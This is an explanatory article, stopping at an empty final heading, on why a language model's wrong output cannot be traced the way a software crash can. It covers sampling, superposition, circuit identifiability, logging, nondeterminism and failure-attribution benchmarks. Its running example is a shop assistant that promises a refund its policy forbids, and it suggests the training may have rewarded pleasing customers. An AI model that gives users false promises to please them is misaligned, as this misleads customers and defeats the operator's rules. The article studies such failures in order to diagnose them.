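# Why a language model's output cannot be traced like a software error

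## What a stack trace shows, and what a language model leaves behind

A stack trace is a list of the function calls that were active when a computer program failed, each with its place in the source code. Programmers use it to work back from a crash to the mistake that caused it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, also runs as a computer program, and its operators can in principle store every number it computes. But when a model gives a customer false information or deletes the wrong file, the program has usually run as its engineers built it to, so a stack trace would not show what went wrong. Engineers have only partial tools for finding out why the model produced that text rather than some other text.

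### The call stack and one crash

A program consists largely of functions, named blocks of instructions that can call one another. When one function calls a second, the computer stores the point where the first should resume. These return points are kept on the call stack, where each call adds an entry to the top and each return removes one. If the program reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, it raises an exception, a signal that normal execution cannot continue. If no other code handles the exception, the program stops and typically prints the contents of the stack. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) defines this output, the stack trace, as an ordered list of frames, one per active call, each typically holding the function's name, its file and a line number.

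Suppose a shop's program prints receipts that include the average price per item. A customer empties the basket and checks out anyway, and the program stops with this message:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "receipt.py", line 10, in <module>
    print_receipt(order)
  File "receipt.py", line 8, in print_receipt
    print(summary(order))
  File "receipt.py", line 5, in summary
    return average(order.total, order.items)
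  File "receipt.py", line 2, in average
    return total / count
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

Software Carpentry's *Exceptions, Status Values and Tracebacks*, a beginners' lesson that uses a similar chain of three functions, advises reading a stack trace from the bottom up. The last line gives the kind of error, and the two lines above it give the location, which is line 2, in `average`. The arithmetic there is correct, since an average is a total divided by a count. The engineer therefore moves up a frame to `summary`, which passes along the number of items in the order, and then to `print_receipt`, whose author did not consider empty orders. The engineer adds a line to `print_receipt` that skips the receipt when the order has no items, then runs the program again on the same empty order, and it does not crash.

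Programmers confirm a suspected cause by rerunning the program. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller defines a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. By that definition, programmers can't call a piece of code the cause of a failure until they have changed it and seen the failure disappear. Zeller describes failures as chains. A programmer writes a defect, some input makes the program execute it, the program's memory enters a wrong state (an "infection", in Zeller's term), and the wrong state spreads until it is visible from outside the program. Debugging means following that chain backwards, which is much easier because a program, unlike an election or an illness, can be rerun as often as needed with one thing changed.

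All this depends on people having written the steps. Somebody named a function `average` and meant it to return an average. An engineer can compare what the code did with what its author intended, and the mismatch is the defect. Zeller remarks that where nobody has specified the correct behaviour, there are "no errors, only surprises", and the programmer has to decide whether each surprise is welcome.

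### When the trace points to the wrong place

Even a stack trace does not always explain a crash. It shows where the program failed, but the mistake that caused the failure may be somewhere else.

*Casper* (Cornu, Barr and colleagues, 2015) starts from a real bug in Apache Commons Math, a Java library. The program crashed at line 88 of an equation solver because a variable there held null, Java's marker for "nothing here". The trace listed line 88 and the call at line 66 that led to it. The null came from line 55 of another class, which had stored it when the program first set up the solver. That code had finished and left the stack long before the crash, so the trace did not show it. Cornu and colleagues point out that, in principle, ten minutes and a million function calls can separate the bad value from the crash. Their tool replaces each null with a stand-in object that behaves the same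 way but logs where it has been. On 14 real bugs, it recovered the full path for 13, and in 11 of those the path included the place where developers had made their fix. For seven bugs in the evaluation, the fix was not in any function on the ordinary stack trace.

Larger samples suggest that this is common. Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj, in *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?*, examined 3,940 fixed bugs in the programming tool Eclipse for which they had a trace and the final code change. Developers had fixed 2,321 of them, almost 60%, in a function on the trace, and in 40% of those cases it was the topmost function. Kong, Riom and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor*, inspected 500 Android crashes by hand and found the fault outside the traced app code in 18% of them, or in 37% of crash types when they counted each type once. They chose crashes that arise inside Android's own framework,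 which are harder than most.

*RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026) tested individual pieces of developers' fixes for memory errors in C and C++ to see which would stop a crash on their own. In a test set of 208 such repair sites, the function to repair was the one that crashed in only 37% of cases, though it was somewhere on the stack in 67%. A repair site is not always the defect, since a patch can merely guard against the symptom. Some traces are close to useless. *XTrace* (2025) describes a crash in a ByteDance app that affected more than 40,000 users a day and left a trace containing only Android system functions. To find where the bad object came from, engineers had to read Android's source code and work out which earlier call to look for.

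A stack trace is a good first clue, but the engineer often has to look further. The missing steps are usually ones that somebody wrote, and recording more of what the program does tends to reveal them. When much of Google Cloud went down on June 12, 2025, the faulty code had been live since May 29. It went unused for two weeks, until a policy update with blank fields reached it and the program crashed on a null value. Google's engineers identified the root cause within ten minutes, according to the company's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

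### How a language model produces one answer

The same shop might run a customer-service assistant built on a language model. Its instructions include the shop's policy of giving no refunds more than 30 days after purchase. A customer writes that a jacket bought 45 days ago has never left its bag, and asks for the money back. The assistant replies that the customer is eligible for a full refund.

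*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) breaks the production of such a reply into stages. First the program splits the shop's instructions and the customer's message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. Then it runs those numbers through the model's weights. Weights are values that training adjusted bit by bit until the model predicted text well and gave the sort of answers its developers wanted, and a large model has billions of them. The intermediate results for this particular text are called activations. The computation ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a selection rule uses the scores to pick one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

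The selection rule often involves chance. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random in proportion to them, which engineers call sampling. Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw favours the top scores. For a token with score sᵢ and a temperature T,

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Say the reply so far reads "You are", and only three continuations matter: "not" with a score of 2, "eligible" with 1 and "welcome" with 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the draw tightens to 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 it loosens to 51%, 31% and 19%. By convention, temperature zero means always taking the highest score. So at temperature 1 the assistant would start down the road to a forbidden refund about one time in four, with the same weights and the same question.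 Operators cannot always turn this dial. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets, and OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5.

Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, and every later step can draw on it. If the assistant first writes that the jacket is unworn and the customer sounds upset, those words become part of the input it uses to compute the answer. Boman cautions that the written reasoning can be wrong or misrepresent what drove the answer, and that the later computation may ignore it. A chain of thought is therefore not a program's source code, although it looks a little like it because it sets out steps in order.

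### A stack trace of the refund

No exception occurs when the assistant promises the refund, so no trace appears. An engineer could still force the serving program, the software that runs the model, to print its stack at the moment it computes the scores behind "eligible". With invented names and much left out, the list might look like this:

```
serve.py      handle_request
generate.py   write_reply
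generate.py   next_token
model.py      run_layers
layer.py      attention
linear.py     matrix_multiply
```

Every function here does what its author intended, including `matrix_multiply`, which multiplies matrices correctly. The list of calls would have been the same if the next token had been "not", because the program makes the same calls for a right answer as for a wrong one. Only the numbers passing through those calls differ, and nobody wrote those numbers with refunds in mind. The model contains no line that compares 45 days with 30 and gets the comparison backwards.

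Zeller's method for finding a defect is to look for the point where the program's state changes from correct to incorrect. An engineer can do that by eye for the receipt program. For the assistant, the shop can tell that the final answer is wrong because it breaks a written policy, but nobody has specified what the activations halfway through the model should be for "no refund after 30 days", so there are no correct intermediate states to compare them with.

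Some of the assistant's failures would be ordinary software errors. If a database lookup had timed out and the policy had never reached the model, the fault would lie in code that people wrote and would probably appear in a log. In the refund example, however, the policy was in the text the model received.

Language models that act through tools, known as agents, leave a record that is closer to a trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats an agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls, as the counterpart of an execution trace in classical software. A trajectory can show at which step an agent opened the wrong file, but the reason is harder to determine from it. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) describes developers facing hundreds of lines of nested tool calls and error messages, where even experienced people struggle to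 tell why the agent failed.

### Three questions for an investigator

"Why did it do that?" combines several questions that need different evidence. The easiest is what happened. To answer it, the shop needs the execution record, which is everything it stored about what the system did: the instructions, the customer's message, the reply, any tool calls, the settings and, if anyone kept them, the model's internal numbers.

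An explanation of an output tells us why the system produced it and not another, and a good one lets us predict what would have changed the result. Even a complete execution record does not provide this, and the difference between the two is the explanation gap. Boman offers a way to start closing the gap by adapting Zeller's rerun to a system with randomness. Engineers change one stage, run the system many times, and compare the error rates before and after. Suppose the shop replays the customer's message 1,000 times and gets 240 forbidden refunds. Its engineers move the refund rule to the end of the instructions, replay the message another 1,000 times and get 40. The error rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, so the position of the rule made a difference. That does not make the position the root cause, the one fault whose removal would have prevented the incident, because the stages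 interact, and clearer wording or a lower temperature might have worked as well.

Chance also limits how fully anyone can explain a single reply. If the model gave "eligible" a probability of 24% and the random draw selected it, the output was partly due to luck. The shop should be more concerned with why the probability was 24% rather than 0.24%, and so with why the model tends to promise refunds across many conversations, even when given the rule. Perhaps it learned from text about shops with generous policies, or perhaps its training rewarded replies that pleased customers. An engineer can usually look up who wrote a line of the receipt program and ask what they were thinking, but no person chose the value of a weight, so there is no one to ask about it.

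A record of a chatbot's reply can be enough to settle a legal dispute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy page ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. That hardly mattered to the ruling, because the screenshot and the policy page were enough to decide who owed whom money. But an Air Canada representative had also told Moffatt that the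 airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, and the screenshot did not show what needed to change.

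## Why a complete record of the computation is not an explanation

Moffatt's screenshot showed only the text of a chat. Suppose the shop had instead stored a complete record of the computation behind its assistant's refund promise, including the model's weights, every activation and each random draw. Its engineers would still face the explanation gap. The record's size is part of the problem, but most of the problem would remain even if the record were small.

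### Seventy trillion operations

The usual estimate of the arithmetic comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model with N parameters, which are mostly its weights, performs roughly 2N operations per token, because the program multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running total. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, adds a smaller amount that grows with the length of the text:

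operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × tokens of context × width

A model with N parameters performs roughly 2N operations per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion. If it has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers (its width), then 1,500 tokens of context add about 2 billion operations, or 1.4%. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the total also approaches 2N as models grow. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 70 trillion operations, not counting those needed to process the prompt. Checking them at one per second would take 2.2 million years.

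The receipt program also runs more machine instructions than anyone would want to read, but its engineer can read the much shorter source code instead. To explain the refund, engineers need a similarly short description of the model's computation, in terms of things like dates, policies and customers, and nobody wrote one.

### What a why-question asks for

Which short description they need depends on the question. In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, the philosopher van Fraassen (1980) tells a story about a guest at tea who sees a tower's shadow approaching and asks, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The host replies that he built the tower to a certain height in honour of a queen, and that the height fixes the length of the shadow. A servant later tells the guest that the host chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace where he had once declared his love. The host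 uses the tower's height to explain the shadow, while the servant uses the shadow to explain the height, and both accounts fit the same measurements of tower, sun and shadow.

Van Fraassen argues that a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives (the contrast class), and that context determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. "Why did the assistant promise a refund?" could mean "rather than refuse one", in which case the answer involves the 30-day rule. It could also mean "rather than offer store credit", and then perhaps the answer is only that the shop's instructions never mention credit. These questions have different answers even though the execution record is the same for both.

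James Woodward's interventionist account, one of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), is close to Zeller's rule for debugging. One factor causes another if changing the first, without interfering with anything else that affects the second, would change the second. If the engineers delete the customer's remark that the jacket never left its bag, and the chance of a refund drops from 24% to 5%, the remark made a difference. If they change 45 days to 300 and the output stays the same, the number of days probably had little influence on it.

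A record of one run contains none of these other runs. Engineers can compute them from the stored weights, but they have to choose which ones to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 50 million variants that differ in one token, and more than a quadrillion that differ in two.

Explanation is less a matter of taste than all this may suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* suggest that an explanation can seem to depend on context merely because someone left the contrast unstated. Once the shop has added "rather than refuse", its question has right and wrong answers. People will still want different amounts of detail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone who wants to make a crude change to a model can be satisfied with a coarser explanation than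 someone who has to guarantee its performance.

### One number, several meanings

Engineers could easily interpret a model's activations if one unit stood for "refund" and another for "more than 30 days". Usually they can't, and a leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). A feature here is roughly a property of the input, such as "mentions a refund", and the dimensions are the separate numbers a layer has to work with.

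Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. With invented labels, such a layer looks like this:

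| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| jacket | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| delivery | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| complaint | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| birthday | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Every feature moves the first unit, so that unit has no single meaning. To check for "refund", the next layer multiplies the two values by the numbers in the refund row and adds the results. A message about a refund scores 1.00, but a message about a jacket scores 0.31, which is a false signal. The network can suppress it by subtracting 0.4 from every score and treating anything below zero as zero. That works as long as features rarely occur together. A message that mentions both a jacket and a birthday produces the values 0.62 and 0.00, the same values as a weak mention of a refund. An engineer therefore can't tell from these values which message came in, however precisely they are recorded.

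The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of units, so a layer with thousands of units has room for far more features than a small one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the main question as how wide a layer must be for its features to be recoverable. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear" how much of their results from toy models carries over to real networks.

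Small groups of neurons can do an identifiable job, even if few single neurons have one clear meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for "the parents are" over "the parents is". The number was this small partly because the study measured neurons at an earlier point than previous studies did, which reduced the number needed about a hundredfold.

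### A chip that people already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether they could work out how a chip operates by applying standard neuroscience methods to a complete record of its activity. They used the MOS 6502, a chip in the Apple I and an early Atari console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Electrical engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the parts that store or add numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their analysis would lead them to that description.

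Jonas and Kording first broke each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether three games would still start. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and breaking any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 each stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that such a transistor is specific to that game, such as Donkey Kong, because the transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, which one game happened to need as it started up. They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of them had a direct role in setting it.

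Some results were correct, but none of the methods recovered the chip's overall design. One analysis identified the clock signal. Another showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results build up, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

A language model can need certain neurons to answer a question correctly even if those neurons don't store the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that mattered most to its answers. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same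 values whatever the question.

The chip study shows that applying standard statistical methods to a complete record doesn't necessarily produce an explanation. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that other methods might succeed. They think they would have done better if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running or had known to look for adders. They only observed the chip starting three games. Researchers studying language models have an advantage because they can choose any input and replace a single activation, but they don't have a known right answer to check their explanations against, as Jonas and Kording did.

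### Several circuits for one answer

There may be no single correct explanation of how a language model produced an output. For example, suppose a controller turns a lamp on when exactly one of two switches is up. It could check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. It could also check whether the first is up and the second down, or the other way round. Both procedures give the same result in all four cases, so nobody can tell which one the controller uses by watching the lamp.

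Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that examining a network's internals often does not settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct. They studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces some behaviour. According to Yavuz's summary, several different circuits produced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

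Nobody can list every explanation for a language model, but researchers can look for a second one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2, a model from 2019, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They found one circuit that completes such sentences, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every test sentence right with the rest of the model's connections switched off. But the model normally runs with all its connections on, so a circuit that can do the task alone may have contributed little to the answer in the ordinary run.

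Two different diagrams can also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones. In four of the five models, a core shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of the performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports less agreement when the form of the task varied. Each circuit worked on the other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. An investigator therefore can't judge from the diagrams whether two circuits differ in any way that matters, and has to test each on the other's inputs.

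Most of these experiments used models with fewer than two billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also give a proof that such alternatives exist in general, assuming that the connections' contributions to the answer roughly add up and that the right answer scores higher than the others by some margin. Large models have far more subsets of connections, so many different subsets should add up to nearly the same total. That is a reason to expect more alternatives in large models, but only to the extent that contributions roughly add up there too.

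### How hard the search can get

Even when a smallest circuit exists, finding it may take too long. A set of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A set of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Cleverer methods than trying everything might exist, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how much they could help. One of their problems is to take a network, one input and a size limit, and find a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network. They proved the problem NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the cases grow. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all possible inputs makes it harder still.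 Settling for a circuit close to the smallest does not help in general either, and nor does keeping the network shallow. (Other theorems limit attribution scores, which rate how much each input contributed to an output.)

The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, simpler networks that language models contain as components, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are also relevant to searches for individual neurons in language models. But the proofs cover only the worst case. Trained networks might have some regular structure that makes the search easier, just as many real scheduling problems are easier than the hardest possible ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

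### Explanations that are good enough to use

They also write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, and they identify an easier target. An engineer can look for any circuit that reproduces the output, rather than the smallest one, and for one neuron in it whose removal changes that output. To find both, the engineer keeps removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, which takes at most one run per neuron. The resulting circuit may include many neurons that do nothing, but the engineer still learns one change that would have altered the output.

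Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a single correct account of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network need not have one true division into parts, and that different descriptions can serve different purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several explanations can be equally simple, so the proposal to choose the simplest one that fits may not single one out. It gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other.

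Whether the lack of a unique explanation does harm depends on the engineer's goal. Yavuz also worked with a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. The interpretability company Goodfire had used an attribution graph, a diagram of estimated causal links inside a model, to pick out 18 neurons in the much larger Qwen3-32B. Removing those neurons changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz got the same change in Qwen3-1.7B by altering just 4 of 12 selected neurons. For some other riddles, either of two groups with no neurons in common changed the answer. An engineer who only wants to change an answer can use either group.

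Preventing a behaviour is harder. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that could do most of the Mary-and-John task on their own. When they removed any one of the three from the full model, it still got at least 99.8% of the sentences right. Its accuracy fell to about 31% only when they removed two or more. If the shop's engineers disabled one component that seemed responsible for promising forbidden refunds, the assistant might keep promising them.

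Yavuz had the weights and the exact input and could rerun the model at will, so it was possible to test each riddle with all 4,096 combinations of the selected neurons. A neuroscientist can't run this kind of experiment, because there is no way to put a brain back into the state it was in a minute ago and change one cell.

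## Logs and exact replay: how well what happened can be recovered

Yavuz needed the model's weights and the exact input to rerun his riddles. A shop whose assistant promised a refund it wasn't allowed to give may have neither. The shop may well rent the model from another company, and it has only the parts of the conversation that its software stored. Its engineers have to establish what happened, and ideally reproduce it, before they can ask why the assistant made the promise.

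### What a log holds

Tan, He and colleagues, in *LLMRCA*, describe the basic unit of such logs, the span. A span records one call to a component and its response, along with the start time, caller, status and other details. Spans nest, so if a customer's message leads to two calls to the model and one to a database, the log has a parent span with three children. Engineers call the whole tree a trace. Unlike a stack trace, it exists for successful requests as well as failed ones, and it keeps the calls that have already returned.

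OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises these records, has a set of conventions for applications built on generative AI. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span for a model call must name the operation and the provider. It should normally also give the following:

- the model requested and the model that answered, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to "gpt-4-0613"
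- the temperature and other settings, and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws, if the request had one
- the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped

Other fields, all opt-in, hold the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the customer's messages, the reply, any documents the application retrieved, and what each tool received and returned. OpenTelemetry tells toolmakers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data.

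OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and still labels them "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of August 21.

### The refund in the log

Suppose the shop's assistant looks up the order before it replies, and the shop has left its logging at the default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual shape of the tree, with one span for the agent, a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool. With invented names and numbers, the refund would leave something like this:

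```
invoke_agent shop-assistant              3.9 s
  chat example-model                     1.2 s
    response model    example-model-0914
    temperature       1.0
    input tokens      1310
    output tokens     24
    finish reason     tool_calls
  execute_tool look_up_order             0.3 s
  chat example-model                     2.4 s
    response model    example-model-0914
    temperature       1.0
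    input tokens      1372
    output tokens     58
    finish reason     stop
```

This log is useful if the complaint is that the assistant was slow. It is nearly useless for the refund complaint because it doesn't show whether the assistant promised anyone money. A correct refusal of similar length would have left the same log.

If the shop had switched on content recording, the log would also contain the 30-day rule, the customer's message, the order record with its purchase date, and the promise. The engineers could then rule out several ordinary faults within minutes by confirming that the policy reached the model and that the database returned the right date. But the conventions' minimum record for each retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score. A shop that stores only those and then edits its refund page can no longer tell which version the model received.

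Good logs help a lot when the fault lies in the parts around the model. Tan and colleagues built an assistant that answers questions from retrieved documents, and added details of the content to its logs and spans. Their tool then ranked the true cause of a poor answer first in about 93% of cases. This result comes from one application. The causes they list for poor answers include unclear prompts, irrelevant search results and an outdated knowledge base, whereas in the refund example all the inputs were fine.

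Even with content recording on, the log of a model call has no fields for activations or for the probabilities of the tokens that the program might have picked instead. Someone with the weights could recompute both by running the same input again, provided the second run matches the first.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

At temperature 1, a second run may differ from the first because the random draws differ. Temperature 0 removes the draws, but hosted models still give varying answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes this variation to the order in which servers add numbers.

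Computers store most of these numbers with a fixed count of digits and round off the rest. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1230 + 4 → 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 → 1240

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total, but in the second, the two 4s together are large enough to change it. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

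Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model produces text, its computation typically includes no step whose result depends on which core of the graphics chip finishes first. In its test, the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. The lab therefore rejected the common theory that repeated runs differ because the chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order.

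The order of addition can change with the size of the batch, which is the group of customers' requests that a server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can take a whole sum of, say, 100 numbers. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the server may split each sum into five sums of 20 and then combine the results, which adds the numbers in a different order. No text leaks from one customer's request into another's, but the number of other people using the service at that moment can alter the last digits of the scores behind the shop's reply, and the shop's log has no record of those people.

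Rounding differences in the last digits seldom matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then computes every later token from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

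The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. It did this for matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales the activations. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the model run more slowly. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics chip, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software, though Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising the code.

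LMSYS used the kernels to build a repeatable mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and described it the same month in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Organizations that run an open-weight model themselves can therefore choose repeatable answers if they accept slower ones, but those that rent a hosted model depend on its provider. Sending the same seed again doesn't guarantee the same answer. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

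To replay a run months later, engineers also need a record of the chip type and software version, because the same calculation can come out differently on another type of chip or another version of the software. For an agent, they need a saved copy of its surroundings, such as the files it opened and the web pages it read, because these may have changed since.

### Finding the step that went wrong

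Without a replay, investigators have to read the log, and an agent's log can be very long. In the user study from *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, ten developers given only raw logs identified the root cause of a failure 42% of the time, and ten people in non-technical jobs did so 18% of the time. The study was small, but it helps explain why researchers have tried using language models to read the logs.

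The standard test comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for instance one that plans and one that browses the web. For each log, a language model has to name the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive error occurred. Zhang and colleagues define that step much as Zeller defines a cause:

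decisive step = the earliest step t such that the run failed, but would have succeeded if step t had been correct

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs to determine the right answers, or almost half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and resolved those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in several ways. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it received the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, the whole-log method was worse than random guessing at finding the step, and on the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. The methods were more useful for spotting patterns across many logs. Over all the logs of one system, each method correctly identified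 the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error.

Newer models and methods do much better on the same benchmark. *FALAT* (2026) uses a search procedure that follows how steps depend on one another. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to several 2026 models without such a procedure. The short logs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

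| Who read the logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | 20% | 8% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) | 46% | 39% |

These were the best step scores that Zheng and colleagues found, and Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. The comparison is rough because all their percentages for long logs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28, so a single log changes a score by more than three points. Still, a current model that reads a long agent log picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

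A model's activations may contain useful information that its written answer doesn't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as it processed the logs. On short logs, the classifier picked the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 14% of the time at best. The classifier had an advantage, though, because it was trained on labelled logs of the same kind.

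Part of the difficulty is that Who&When's logs store what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded that developers could not reliably find the decisive step from such a log in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the full inputs and a description of each system. An AI agent that searched these complete logs found the right step 30% of the time. Its score fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without either the inputs or the system descriptions. Those inputs are largely what OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. TraceElephant also includes working copies of the systems, and when the agent could change something at a suspected step and rerun the system from there, its score rose to 33%.

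The faulty step is also hard to identify because the answer depends on which definition is used. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 6. Who&When places the decisive error at step 4, because correcting it would have saved the run, while TraceElephant places it at step 6, because the system could still have recovered until then. Even with one set of rules, the experts who labelled TraceElephant often disagreed at first. Their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

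A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids much of this by planting the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. They therefore know what caused each failure, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. Planted errors also may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves.

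### A perfect replay of the refund

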